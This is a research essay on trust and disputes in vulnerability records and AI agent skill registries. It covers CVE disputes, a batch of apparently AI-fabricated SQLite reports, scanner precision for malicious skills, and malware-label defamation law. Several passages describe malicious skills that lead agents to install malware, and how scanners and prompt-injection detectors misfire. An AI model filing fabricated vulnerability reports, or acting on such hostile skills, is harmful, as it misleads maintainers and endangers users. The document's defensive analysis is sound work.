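In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), Tod Beardsley, a security researcher and CVE Board member, counted disputed and rejected CVE records, grouped by the year in their identifiers. He ran the audit on January 7, 2026.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 31,103 | 38,912 | 40,480 |
| Still tagged as disputed | 126 | 105 | 120 |
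| Rejected after being disputed | 17 | 82 | 18 |
| Rejected after publication, without a dispute tag | 69 | 108 | 85 |
| Rejected before publication | 517 | 547 | 1,545 |

The program withdrew 103 published records from 2025, 18 of them after a dispute. Most rejected identifiers had never been published. Typically, a CNA had reserved a number and then found that the bug was a duplicate or wasn't a vulnerability.

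Disputes were rare in all three years. Fewer than one record in 200 had a disputed tag, even counting disputes that ended in rejection. Beardsley suggests that most records may be basically sound, or that disputing one may take so much work that few people bother.

The figures for 2024 count somewhat against the first explanation. Of the 187 disputed records from that year, the program eventually rejected 82, or 44%, compared with 12% for 2023 and 13% for 2025. If nearly all records were sound, disputes would rarely succeed. But a few batches of bad reports could have produced the 2024 figure, and some of the 2025 records were only days old when audited.

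More direct evidence also suggests that disputes are laborious. Stenberg (2023) at first couldn't find any public way to ask MITRE for a rejection, although he later found an online form. The CVE Board's January 2026 minutes describe coordination by email among several organisations as inefficient and hard to track.

Even a simple dispute can take months, as happened in another curl case. A researcher reported a bug in how curl checks the identity of websites whose names begin with a dot, which isn't allowed in normal internet names. Curl fixed the bug but declined to assign an identifier because an attack would need a very unlikely combination of conditions. The researcher disputed that decision. Stenberg reports in *a CVE dispute* that MITRE contacted curl in February, May and June 2026, and that he gave essentially the same answer each time. MITRE sided with curl on June 24, more than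 four months after the dispute reached the project.

That dispute never produced a record, so it doesn't appear in Beardsley's figures and wouldn't appear in a later audit. The figures also omit disputes that ended with a corrected record and no tag, and false records that nobody has noticed. A false record about curl attracts attention because curl has an active security team, but there may be no one to challenge a false record about an abandoned program. Beardsley's first explanation may still be partly right, but a low dispute rate doesn't show that the records are accurate. Similarly, a low rate of appeals from publishers wouldn't show that a skill registry was accurate.

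### Fabricated reports

In late July 2026, a new account on GitHub posted 55 vulnerability reports within days. Many concerned SQLite, a database engine built into a vast number of programs, and several soon had CVE records. Berger (2026) checked the SQLite claims for the software-security company JFrog in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*. The reports cited code that was missing from the named versions or unrelated to the supposed bug. The example attacks didn't cause a crash. JFrog concluded that 54 of the 55 reports were fabrications, apparently written by AI, and that the remaining one described a real bug with false details.

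The records looked official by then. The NVD had rated the SQLite flaws as critical, and so had CISA in its additions to the records. Red Hat briefly gave one entry the maximum score of 10 before lowering it to 7.6. The function blamed in that entry was added to SQLite a year after the supposedly affected version was released, according to The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented*.

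People who knew the code quickly recognized the reports as false. Nair (2026) opened a ticket in Red Hat's bug tracker on the morning of July 28, asking package maintainers to check one of the records. A maintainer closed it less than five hours later, calling that record and another "completely bogus". SQLite's creator, Richard Hipp, posted a public warning the next day. In *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, Hipp (2026) complained that MITRE seemed to accept records from anyone without validation but demanded plenty of validation before taking one down.

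MITRE requires only a low standard of evidence. A person requesting an identifier must name the affected product, classify the flaw, and state a good-faith belief that it is real. MITRE then assesses the evidence "to the extent practical". It can't have expert knowledge of every product, so a confident report about a real program can receive an identifier even if it is wrong.

The correction came much faster than in the curl cases. On July 30, the day JFrog published its findings, MITRE appeared to have rejected the whole batch, according to *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026). It probably helped that the falsehoods were easy to check, SQLite is famous, and a security company had published the evidence. Someone falsely accused of a flaw in a little-known skill could count on, at most, the claim being easy to check. Rejecting the whole batch may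 also have removed the record of the one real bug in it.

### The database backlog and the July 2026 meeting

The NVD once gave human reviewers a chance to catch bad records. Its parent agency, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), added a severity score, the type of weakness and a list of affected products to each record. NIST fell behind in early 2024 and had more than 27,000 unprocessed records by the end of 2025.

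Since April 15, 2026, NIST has prioritised some records for enrichment and listed the rest without scheduling them (NIST, 2026). AlgeriaTech names three priority groups: flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in certain critical software. The NVD also no longer routinely adds its own score when a CNA has supplied one, and it moved most of the backlog from before March 1 into the "Not Scheduled" category, according to The Hacker News (2026).

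A typical skill or small MCP server won't be in any of the priority groups. A flaw in one can still get a CVE record, but users will often have only the CNA's judgement of its severity. This may spare some developers an inflated score like curl's 9.8, though the SQLite episode shows that such scores can still happen.

On the same day that JFrog exposed the fabrications, the CVE Program held an online meeting about AI and vulnerability discovery. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered. The official notes (CVE Program, 2026) describe sharply rising workloads, duplicate reports, false positives, backlogs and burnout. Several participants said that crude AI-written reports were giving way to ones that looked professional even when they were wrong. Participants reached no clear consensus on broad changes to the program.

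Some of the increase is good news, since AI also finds real flaws. A GitHub manager told a conference in August that inaccurate reports had flooded maintainers in the first four months of the year but that most reports since then had been valid. GitHub had already issued more than 7,000 identifiers in 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, fabricated reports ceased to be a problem for curl after it stopped paying for bug reports, but Stenberg expected the growing number of good ones to overwhelm some projects.

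The program has temporarily made OpenAI and Anthropic CNAs so that they can assign identifiers to flaws their models find in certain software. CISA's representative predicted that the program would "find a way to scale", but Katie Noble, a member of the CVE Board, said she didn't think it could keep up.

A tool proposed at the July meeting would have helped with SQLite. MINT, which researchers at the University of California, Irvine, are developing, checks whether the files and functions cited in a report exist before a person reviews it. An agent registry could run the same check on every report it receives with little effort. This would save people from investigating code that doesn't exist, though it wouldn't prove that a report was true.

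### What agent registries can borrow

The neutral identifier is the most useful part of the CVE system for a registry to copy, because people can use it even if they disagree about a flaw's severity or existence. The CVE Program already offers identifiers for vulnerable agent components, since its rules forbid CNAs from refusing one solely because a product uses AI. A registry could give its own warnings permanent identifiers, including warnings about malicious skills, which CVE mostly excludes.

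The CVE system's practice of showing disputes publicly is also worth copying. A publisher's reply should appear next to the warning, with the reasons and the objector's name. In a message to the board's mailing list, a member of the CVE Program (2017) proposed recording those details so that users could judge a dispute for themselves. Since May 2026, the program has also let six companies, including Microsoft and Red Hat, add statements to CVE records about how a flaw affects their products (CVE Program, *CVE Announce*, 2026).

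An indefinite dispute tag would work badly for accusations of malice, however. A software project can survive a contested bug report, as curl has, but a label reading "malicious (disputed)" would drive away most users whether or not it was true. A registry therefore needs to decide such claims and withdraw the label if the evidence doesn't support it. It would have to suspend downloads first and hear the appeal quickly afterwards, because eight business days is reasonable for discussing a number overflow but too long to leave a password stealer available.

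Remote MCP servers are also hard to track by version because they run on the operator's computers, and the operator can change the code at any time without releasing a new version. There may be no version number at all. CVE has a tag for flaws in products that exist only as hosted services, and a record can give dates in place of versions. That is enough if the operator admits the flaw. If the operator denies it, outsiders usually can't obtain the old code to test the claim, although they could with SQLite. Anyone who reports a flaw in a remote server should therefore save the tool descriptions it supplied, the requests they made and the responses they received, with the time of each.

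## False positives and what a scanner verdict is worth

People who knew SQLite's code recognised the fabricated reports within hours, but no registry has enough experts to examine every skill that way. ClawHub listed 67,453 skills at the end of May 2026 and relies on scanners to screen them. A scanner verdict is the label, such as benign, suspicious or malicious, that an automated checker gives a component. A registry or researcher needs to know how often such verdicts are right before repeating one in public.

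Recall is the share of harmful components that a scanner flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless components that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged components that are harmful, so it matters most to someone about to make an accusation. Precision depends on how common harmful components are, and a scanner's precision in a laboratory test may therefore be very different from its precision on a registry.

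*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested Skill Scanner, an open-source tool from the networking company Cisco, on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. The scanner flagged 73 of the malicious skills (91% recall) and 33 of the benign ones (a 55% false-positive rate), so its precision was 69%. With the same recall and false-positive rate on ClawHub, where malicious skills are much rarer, its precision would be about 0.5%.

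### Why most flagged skills would be harmless

Suppose that a share p of a registry's skills is malicious. This share is the base rate. A scanner with recall r correctly flags p × r of the catalogue. If its false-positive rate is f, it also wrongly flags (1 − p) × f of the catalogue. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision:

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

In the Cisco test, 57% of the skills were malicious. ClawHub's automated review labelled only 206 of the 67,453 skills (0.3%) as malicious, according to Koc and colleagues. The calculations here assume that those 206 verdicts are correct and that all the other skills are harmless. People have confirmed some of the malicious skills in the dataset, but OpenClaw's foundation has not released their labels.

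At a recall of 0.91, Cisco's scanner would find 187 of the 206 malicious skills. At a false-positive rate of 0.55, it would also flag 36,986 of the 67,247 other skills, so only about one flagged skill in 200 would be malicious.

Two other studies report different rates. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted only Cisco's more serious alerts and measured a recall of 2.5% and a false-positive rate of 1.1%. In *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), VirusTotal detected 87.9% of 703 malicious skills collected from real registries and raised four false alarms on 4,000 benign skills.

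| Scanner and study | Recall | False-positive rate | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | Precision on ClawHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, Truong-Le and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.55 | 187 | 36,986 | 0.5% |
| Cisco, Wang and colleagues | 0.025 | 0.011 | 5 | 740 | 0.7% |
| VirusTotal, Guo and colleagues | 0.879 | 0.001 | 181 | 67 | 73% |

Counting only Cisco's serious alerts removes nearly all the false alarms but also nearly all the correct detections, so precision hardly changes. VirusTotal's estimated precision is over 100 times higher than Cisco's because its false-positive rate in the test was so low.

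To reach 90% precision on ClawHub while finding 90% of the malicious skills, a scanner can wrongly flag at most about one harmless skill in 3,300. Small tests can't demonstrate such a low rate. A scanner that raised no false alarms on 60 harmless skills could still have a true false-positive rate of nearly 5%. Researchers would need to test almost 10,000 harmless skills, with no false alarms, to be reasonably confident that the rate was below one in 3,300. The same arithmetic applies to scanners that look for malware in model files.

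### How uncertain the base rate is

A malicious verdict doesn't always mean that a skill attacks the person who installs it. One of the 206 malicious verdicts went to a browser-automation skill that openly advertised ways around CAPTCHAs and bot detection. Koc and colleagues compare it to a hacking tool, which a registry can reasonably refuse to distribute even if the installer isn't the victim. Calling this skill malware would mislead most readers.

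The true number of malicious skills could also be much higher than 206. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 on two other registries, which implies a base rate of 0.16%. But when they rechecked a sample of their unconfirmed candidates, they classified 93% of it as "dormant malware" whose triggers the tests had not set off. If this held for all the unconfirmed candidates, the base rate would be about 4%, though that fits poorly with their finding that most of the unconfirmed skills with runtime alarms were legitimate tools. Even at 4%, only about 7% of the skills that Cisco's scanner flags at its most sensitive setting would be malicious.

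Base rates can also change quickly. At the 12% base rate that Koi found on ClawHub at the start of February 2026, the same scanner would have had a precision of about 18%. The same verdict therefore deserves more weight during an attack campaign than in a quiet month.

### The 73% estimate does not survive a direct check

The estimate of VirusTotal's precision is uncertain even if the base rate is right. It rests on only four false alarms, so with sampling error alone, the true precision could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

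The choice of benign skills is a larger problem. Guo and colleagues used the 4,000 most-downloaded skills that had passed ClawHub's security screening, reasoning that mistakes about popular skills affect the most people. But VirusTotal is part of that screening, so many of the skills it would have wrongly flagged had probably already been excluded from the test.

If VirusTotal performed as well on ClawHub as it did in the test, it would flag about 248 skills. Koc and colleagues report that it flagged 5,225, counting both "suspicious" and "malicious" results. ClawHub's final verdict was malicious for 150 of those (2.9%), suspicious for 3,228 and clean for 1,847.

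VirusTotal's true precision may differ from 2.9%, because some of the suspicious skills may be malicious and ClawHub's reviewer could be wrong where the two disagree. The comparison also isn't independent, because the reviewer sees VirusTotal's result before reaching its verdict. But anyone who published all 5,225 names as malicious would be accusing the makers of more than 5,000 skills without the registry's support.

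A third study, *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), reports that VirusTotal had flagged 36% of the 12,213 ClawHub skills for which the study had a result. The other two studies put the share at 0.1% and 8%. Different samples and dates explain some of the variation. The studies may also have counted different outputs, because VirusTotal combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines and has an AI reviewer, Code Insight, that comments on risky-looking code.

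### Scanners seldom flag the same skills

Two large studies compared scanners with one another, which doesn't require knowing which skills are malicious. Koc and colleagues collected the results of three scanners for the newest public version of every ClawHub skill that had a verdict. VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware. A static analyser searches the text and code for dangerous patterns without running anything. NVIDIA's SkillSpector examines a skill's instructions to the agent and the access it requests. A language model, nearly always OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then issued the final verdict based on these results and information about the skill's origin.

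At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half the catalogue. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. All three scanners flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the catalogue. Agreement between any two scanners was only slightly better than chance.

Some of this disagreement is expected because the scanners look for different things. SkillSpector raised an advisory on 32,856 skills, including a third of those that ClawHub rated clean. One of these skills openly copies meeting notes to the user's computer through the user's existing login. The access is real and worth knowing about, but the skill works as described.

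Most skills flagged by all three scanners did not have a malicious verdict from ClawHub. SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 malicious skills, so at most 14 of the 468 skills flagged by all three, or 3%, had a malicious verdict. Koc and colleagues attribute the low number to SkillSpector's focus on instructions and permissions rather than malware. A simpler explanation in their data is that SkillSpector had no result for the other 192 malicious skills. It flagged all 14 that it had results for, but 14 is too few to judge how well it detects malware.

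ClawHub's final verdicts also included "suspicious", which it gave to 25,504 skills, or 38% of its catalogue. The label covers unclear documentation, broad permissions and risky default settings, and means that users should review the skill before trusting it. One suspicious skill, a remote control for Roku televisions from a known OpenClaw maintainer, did what it claimed, but its documentation didn't properly disclose some of the ways to send it commands. For 77% of the suspicious skills, neither VirusTotal nor the static analyser had found anything.

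Holzbauer and colleagues found similar disagreement on skills.sh. They compared three scanners used by that registry with Cisco's scanner and their own language-model classifier. All five had examined 27,111 skills.

| Number of scanners that flagged the skill | Skills |
|---|---|
| None | 18,709 |
| One | 6,032 |
| Two | 1,629 |
| Three | 540 |
| Four | 168 |
| Five | 33 |

Nearly a third of the skills had at least one flag, and 72% of those had only one. Grouping results by repository makes the problem worse. Across skills.sh, 19% of skills had a flag from at least one scanner, but 46% of code repositories contained at least one such skill, as did 61% of repositories with widely installed skills. A repository with 50 skills has 50 chances to trigger a false alarm, so condemning publishers over a single flag would most penalize the most productive ones.

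### Why one scanner gets such different results

Cisco's scanner caught nine in ten malicious skills in one study and one in 40 in another.

| Study and setting | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues, without a language model | 91% | 55% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues, with a small language model | 85% | 67% |
| Guo and colleagues, without a language model | 36% | 10% |
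| Guo and colleagues, with a larger language model | 93% | 37% |
| Wang and colleagues, without a language model | 2.5% | 1.1% |

One reason is the rule for turning alerts into a verdict. In the test without a language model, Truong-Le and colleagues counted a skill as malicious if the scanner raised even one alert, because this rule had worked best on a separate set of skills. But the median number of alerts was one for both malicious and benign skills. Wang and colleagues counted only alerts that Cisco rates high or critical, and they gave Cisco's scanner only the main instruction text of each skill. Skills can also contain scripts, so the result is weak evidence of how well the scanner works on complete skills.

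A scanner's measured recall also depends on which malicious skills it is tested on. Guo and colleagues combined their 703 real examples with 27 samples from scanners' own test suites and 3,214 skills that they generated to cover a wide range of attacks. They ran each generated skill in an isolated environment to confirm that it worked. VirusTotal's recall was 87.9% on the real examples but only 21.6% on the whole collection. Two accounts had published 81% of the real examples, and 87% of those 703 examples worked by getting the user or agent to install malware. VirusTotal is good at recognising known malware, so it scores high on a sample dominated by one such campaign. The 87.9% figure better indicates what VirusTotal would have caught in that campaign, but it doesn't predict how well it will detect the next one.

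Benign skills can differ just as much between tests. Wang and colleagues merged 13 public collections into a set of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills and trained simple classifiers on their wording. When they split the skills at random into training and test sets, their best classifier wrongly flagged 9% of the benign ones. When they tested it on collections it had not seen in training, it still caught 96% of the malicious skills but wrongly flagged 62% of the benign ones. The classifier seems to have learned what benign skills looked like in particular collections and to have treated unfamiliar ones as malicious.

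The labels aren't always reliable. Wang and colleagues removed 34 skills that were labeled malicious in one collection and benign in another. Truong-Le and colleagues developed and tested their system using 300 skills labeled benign, but 200 of these came from a curated list whose safety they had not checked. If some of those were malicious, a few of the scanners' apparent false alarms were correct.

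A scanner can have perfect recall and still be useless. Guo and colleagues also tested Attention Tracker, a prompt injection detector that wasn't designed for skills, and it flagged every malicious skill along with all 4,000 benign ones.

### What sets off a false alarm

Liu and colleagues examined false alarms from Cisco's scanner by hand and found three common causes. The scanner matched words regardless of meaning, so it flagged re.compile, a harmless Python function that prepares a text search, as a sign of code injection. It treated documentation and test files like working code, so it flagged a made-up password in an example as a leaked one. It also flagged routine maintenance, such as deleting temporary files while building a software package, as an attempt to destroy data.

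They estimate that at most 1.1% of the flags from Cisco's scanner were correct. They report 99.6% precision for their own method, which adds test runs and human review, but this comparison is unfair to Cisco. Half of the 300 skills in their evaluation were ones the same method had already confirmed as malicious. The other half were benign skills that had triggered no alerts in their initial scan, so the evaluation left out the ambiguous cases that cause most false alarms.

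Looking at the project a skill belongs to can help identify false positives. Holzbauer and colleagues took skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own classifier had flagged, and used a language model to compare each one with the rest of its GitHub project. A skill that deletes cloud servers looks alarming by itself but makes sense in a project for managing cloud servers. After this check, only 15 of 2,887 cases still involved a suspicious project. The check cost about one cent per skill or less.

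Some of the other 2,872 may still have been unsafe, because the language model received only short excerpts from each project. Two researchers inspected 18 projects by hand and judged them all benign, but a sample that small can't rule out that as many as 15% were malicious. The study shows that most of the original flags were weak evidence of malice, which is enough to argue against publishing them as accusations.

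Running the skill can also help. Truong-Le and colleagues built a system that runs each skill in an isolated environment and gives the results to a group of language models. It caught 68 of 80 malicious test skills and wrongly flagged five of 60 benign ones. Cisco's scanner, at its default settings, wrongly flagged 33 of the benign skills. At the rates measured for Truong-Le's system, only about 3% of the skills it flagged on ClawHub would be malicious.

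One of the five mistakes involved a research assistant skill. Its documentation told users to download and run a company's installation script, and it sent a password-like key to the service that had issued it. In its report, the system rated the installation command benign with 100% confidence and noted that the test run had revealed no malware, yet it concluded that the skill was malware, with a score of 92 out of 100. Anyone who read the full report would have noticed the contradiction, but a registry that showed only the verdict would have hidden it. Scanners can also make the opposite mistake, so a clean scan doesn't prove that a skill is safe.

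### The ClawSec case

Security tools are especially prone to false alarms because they have to handle the things they protect against. ClawSec is a set of defensive skills for OpenClaw from Prompt Security, a company that sells AI security products. A user who had installed the main package tried to add two more skills listed in ClawSec's catalogue. ClawHub blocked one, clawsec-scanner, as malware and refused to install it even when the user tried to override the block. It flagged the other, clawsec-clawhub-checker, as suspicious, citing VirusTotal's Code Insight, but let the user install it.

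The user did so and read the code. The checker looks up a skill's reputation before installation. To do this, it starts other programs, reads and writes files, and changes part of the main ClawSec package. An attacker might do all these things, but the user found they matched the checker's documented purpose. The code contained no built-in passwords, disguised sections or direct network connections.

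Another registry, agentskill.sh (2026), had already reached a very different verdict on March 1, when it gave the checker a security score of 98 out of 100. It listed two minor issues: the checker used a hidden folder in the user's home directory, and its description linked to ClawSec's website.

The blocked skill is harder to judge because the user could not install it to read its code. According to skills.sh's *clawsec scanner* (2026), the skill searches software for leaked passwords and for weaknesses such as command injection, in which hostile text becomes a system command. Such a tool has to describe what it looks for, so its files can resemble an attack. Something similar probably happened to another defensive skill. ClawHub's *ClawProof Security Scanner* page shows that the registry held the skill for review because it contained phrases typical of prompt injection, although the language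 model that reviewed it had judged it benign.

An independent audit gives some support to the view that blocking clawsec-scanner was a mistake. Socket's *clawsec-scanner* (2026), published by a software-security company on May 15, describes the skill as "mostly purpose-aligned security tooling" and "not confirmed malware". Socket still issued a warning, partly because the skill ran untrusted code from other components to test them. That is a real risk, but it does not mean the skill is malicious. According to its current description on skills.sh, the skill analyses such code without running it, so Prompt Security may have changed the design.

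The skill remained available through skills.sh, but it is unclear whether ClawHub ever lifted or explained its block. Socket may also have examined a different version from the one ClawHub blocked. The user had asked ClawSec's developers whether the block was a false alarm or whether someone had tampered with the skill. In its message, ClawHub said only that the skill was "flagged as malicious" and gave no evidence either way.

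### How sure to be before publishing

Nobody can wait for certainty, because a password stealer does damage while people investigate it. A simple calculation shows how much confidence is enough to name a component publicly. Let q be the probability that the component is harmful. Compared with staying silent, let b be the benefit of a true accusation, such as preventing thefts, and c the harm of a false one, such as a developer's lost income and reputation.

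Publishing brings the benefit b with probability q and the cost c with probability 1 − q. It does more good than harm on average when q × b is greater than (1 − q) × c. Rearranging this gives the threshold:

publish when q > c / (c + b)

If a false accusation does as much harm as a true one prevents, naming a tool or model does more good than harm on average only when the probability that it is unsafe is above 50%. That threshold rises to 90% if a false accusation does nine times as much harm as a true one prevents.

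The threshold for adding a warning label such as "unreviewed; may be unsafe" is low because the label is fairly easy to retract and doesn't accuse anyone of a crime. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the label does one unit of harm to a harmless developer through lost installs before the registry removes it, and prevents four units of harm when the skill is dangerous. The registry should then add the label if the chance that the skill is dangerous is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%.

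A false public charge of malice against a named publisher does much more harm, because it can follow the person to other projects and jobs. The charge may also add little protection if the registry has already warned users or stopped downloads. If a false charge does 20 units of harm and a true one adds one unit of benefit, the probability of malice must exceed 20 / (20 + 1), or about 95%, to justify making the charge. This threshold is lower when the publisher has other dangerous components in circulation, or when past users need to replace stolen passwords, because a true charge then adds more benefit.

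By these figures, a precision of 73% would justify a warning label but not a charge of malice, and a precision of 0.5% or 3% would justify neither. Further evidence can raise the probability that a flagged skill is malicious. If a reviewer confirms 90% of malicious skills and mistakenly confirms 10% of harmless ones, a confirmation would multiply the odds of malice by nine. At 73% precision, the odds would rise from about 2.7:1 to about 24:1, a probability of 96%. At 0.5% precision, the same confirmation would raise the probability to only about 4%.

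This works only if the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the scanner's. A reviewer who reads the scanner's summary instead of the code will tend to repeat its errors. Two scanners that use similar language models will also tend to make the same errors. Liu and colleagues had two reviewers work separately for this reason. Even when both reviewers confirmed a skill, Liu and colleagues published neither its author's name nor its address, and they left ambiguous cases for the registries to decide.

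The formula also has limits. It treats each warning separately, but a registry that put warnings on 38% of its catalogue would probably teach users to ignore them. It assumes the publisher cares equally about everyone affected, but a security vendor gains attention from an accusation, while the accused developer suffers most of the harm if it is wrong. It also compares publishing now only with never publishing, although a registry can often suspend downloads for a day while somebody reads the code.

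As with postmark-mcp, a warning that only describes the code avoids much of this uncertainty. Anyone could confirm that clawsec-clawhub-checker starts other programs and modifies files, and a label limited to those facts would have been accurate whatever the developer intended.

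## Malware labels in court: fact, opinion and defamation

A warning is also easier to defend in court if it describes what a component does without guessing at its developer's motives. In Enigma v. Malwarebytes, the leading US case on malware labels, a security company called a competitor's programs "threats" and its website "malicious". Since the lawsuit began in 2016, judges have disagreed about whether these words state facts or opinions, and no court has yet decided whether the labels were accurate.

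### What a publisher can sue for

A publisher who objects to a warning in the United States can bring several kinds of claims. Defamation law protects the reputation of a person or company, while trade libel concerns false statements about a product. The Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, also lets businesses sue over false advertising. A publisher can also claim that a warning wrongly interfered with its customers. The details vary by state. The two interference claims in the table follow New York law, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied to part of *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2023).

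| Claim | What the publisher must show | Fault required |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | A false statement of fact about the publisher, made to somebody else, that harms its reputation | At least negligence; "actual malice" if the publisher is a public figure |
| Trade libel | A false statement about a product that causes specific financial losses | Usually knowledge that the statement was false, or reckless disregard for the truth |
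| False advertising | A false or misleading statement of fact in interstate commercial advertising that tends to deceive many customers, is likely to affect what they buy, and injures the publisher or is likely to | None, so an honest mistake can be enough |
| Interference with business relations | The defendant knew of a business relationship, intentionally interfered with it and damaged it | Acting only out of malice, or using dishonest, unfair or improper means |
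| Interference with contract | The defendant knew of a valid contract and caused a customer to break it, without justification and at a cost to the publisher | Intent |

A speaker acts with actual malice if they know a statement is false or seriously doubt its truth, whether or not they feel any spite. The Supreme Court created this test for defamation suits by public officials in 1964 and later extended it to public figures, who can include people and companies with a prominent role in a public controversy. A private person usually only needs to prove negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. The maintainer of a small calendar skill would probably count as a private person, but a company that promotes its agent platform nationally might not.

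Someone who reads the code, reproduces the harmful behaviour and asks the publisher about it has good evidence of reasonable care, even if their conclusion turns out to be wrong. A list of "malicious skills" that included every ClawHub skill flagged by VirusTotal would be much harder to defend if whoever published it knew that ClawHub itself had judged few of those skills malicious.

The actual malice test can strongly protect a speaker, as a recent case shows. LabMD, a cancer-screening laboratory that has since closed, sued over statements by the chief executive of the cybersecurity company Tiversa that a file of private health information had been "exposed" and "leaked". *Tiversa Escapes LabMD's Final Defamation Claims* (Santoni, 2026) reports that a federal magistrate dismissed the last of the claims in May 2026 because LabMD could not show actual malice. The ruling does not establish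 that the statements were true, and it came nearly 20 years after the events in dispute, so even a successful defence can take a long time.

### Truth, opinion and anti-SLAPP laws

Truth defeats a defamation claim, even if the speaker got minor details wrong. When the subject is of public concern, US law generally requires the plaintiff to prove that the statement was false.

The First Amendment also protects opinions, but adding "in my opinion" to an accusation is not enough to protect it. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that an opinion can be defamatory if it implies a factual claim that can be proved false. "In my opinion, this skill steals passwords" still implies that the skill steals passwords. An opinion is much safer if the speaker sets out the true facts behind it, because readers can then judge for themselves.

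Most US states also have laws against "strategic lawsuits against public participation" (anti-SLAPP laws), which help defendants end weak lawsuits over public speech early. In California, the defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show a realistic chance of winning. If it can't, the court strikes the claim and normally orders the plaintiff to pay the defendant's legal fees.

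Anti-SLAPP laws protect a university researcher better than a security vendor. California's law excludes many statements that companies make about competitors' products while promoting their own, and federal courts don't apply it to Lanham Act claims. In October 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled that defendants who lose an anti-SLAPP motion in federal court cannot appeal immediately. A researcher with a good defence may therefore have to pay for much more of the case before an appeals court reviews it.

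### Section 230 before Enigma

Security companies also have a defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from many lawsuits. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2019), Congress was reacting to a New York ruling that made online services that filtered some offensive posts responsible for the ones they missed.

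Section 230(c)(2) protects a service that restricts access in good faith to material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". It also protects companies that give users the technical means to block such material, but that part of the statute doesn't include the good-faith condition.

In Zango v. Kaspersky (2009), the Ninth Circuit held that this protection covers security software. Kaspersky's antivirus program had blocked Zango's software, which showed users advertising. Zango had given up the argument that its software was not "objectionable", so the court didn't consider whether a security company could apply that word to anything it liked. Judge Raymond Fisher warned in a separate opinion that a broad reading could protect anticompetitive blocking. *Ninth Circuit Restricts Immunity for Filtering Objectionable Content*, an analysis by the law firm Cooley,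 notes that for more than ten years afterwards no court found that a maker of security software could be liable on those grounds.

### Enigma v. Malwarebytes, ruling by ruling

Enigma and Malwarebytes both sell software that removes malware, and for eight years neither flagged the other's products. According to the Northern District of California's *Enigma Software Group USA LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc*, Malwarebytes changed its criteria for "potentially unwanted programs" (PUPs) on October 5, 2016. Its products then began to quarantine Enigma's SpyHunter 4 and RegHunter 2 and list them as PUPs and threats, and Enigma sued two days later.

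Malwarebytes regarded Enigma's programs as scareware, which uses alarming graphics to persuade people that harmless files are a problem. Enigma alleged that Malwarebytes was retaliating because Enigma had sued Bleeping Computer, a software review website, and demanded evidence from Malwarebytes for that case. Enigma had accused the website of taking commissions from Malwarebytes. In December 2016 Enigma released an installer that disabled Malwarebytes's products. Malwarebytes responded by blocking Enigma's web domains with a message calling them malicious.

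| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | District court | Dismissed the case under Section 230 |
| September 2019, amended in December | Ninth Circuit | Revived the case, because Section 230 doesn't protect blocking driven by anticompetitive motives |
| 2020 | Supreme Court | Declined to hear Malwarebytes's appeal |
| August 2021 | District court | Dismissed the case again, because the labels were opinions |
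| June 2023 | Ninth Circuit | Revived most of the case, because "malicious" and "threat" can be statements of fact |
| June 2024 | District court | Refused to dismiss the remaining claims |

The 2024 order appears to be the latest published ruling, and there is no sign of a later judgment or settlement. All six decisions came before any trial, when judges assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decide only whether they would amount to a valid claim. No court has found that SpyHunter was harmless or that Malwarebytes labelled it in bad faith.

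In 2019, two of the three judges distinguished the case from Zango because Enigma and Malwarebytes were competitors. They pointed out that Congress had listed a competitive free market among the goals of Section 230. Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented, arguing that the law's broad wording contained no exception for competitors.

The amended opinion dropped an earlier statement that blocking couldn't depend on who made the software. The law professor Eric Goldman welcomed that change in *Ninth Circuit Doubles Down on Bad Ruling That Undermines Cybersecurity*, although he had supported Malwarebytes and disliked the rest of the ruling. The change is important for agent registries because a registry that has found hundreds of malicious skills from one account, as ClawHub did with hightower6eu, has good reason to distrust that account's next upload.

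The court did not define "anticompetitive animus", the motive that removes protection. Another law professor, Rebecca Tushnet (2020), asked in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* whether this animus requires something like an antitrust violation, and whether a company without market power could have it at all.

In March 2020 the district court dismissed a similar lawsuit against Malwarebytes by Asurvio, formerly PC Drivers, which makes software for updating device drivers. The company had complained that people who clicked on its links ended up on a page selling Malwarebytes's product (*PC Drivers v. Malwarebytes*, N.D. Cal. 2019). Section 230 still protected Malwarebytes because Asurvio was not a direct competitor (Tushnet, *Asurvio LP v. Malwarebytes*, 2020). The court also considered the labels opinions.

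The same court relied on Asurvio when it dismissed Enigma's case in 2021. According to Goldman's *As Expected, Malwarebytes Defeats Enigma’s Lawsuit Without Section 230’s Help*, the court reasoned that Malwarebytes had disclosed its criteria and that users could release a program from quarantine. Malwarebytes announced the dismissal as a win in a "final ruling", but the Ninth Circuit reversed most of it in 2023.

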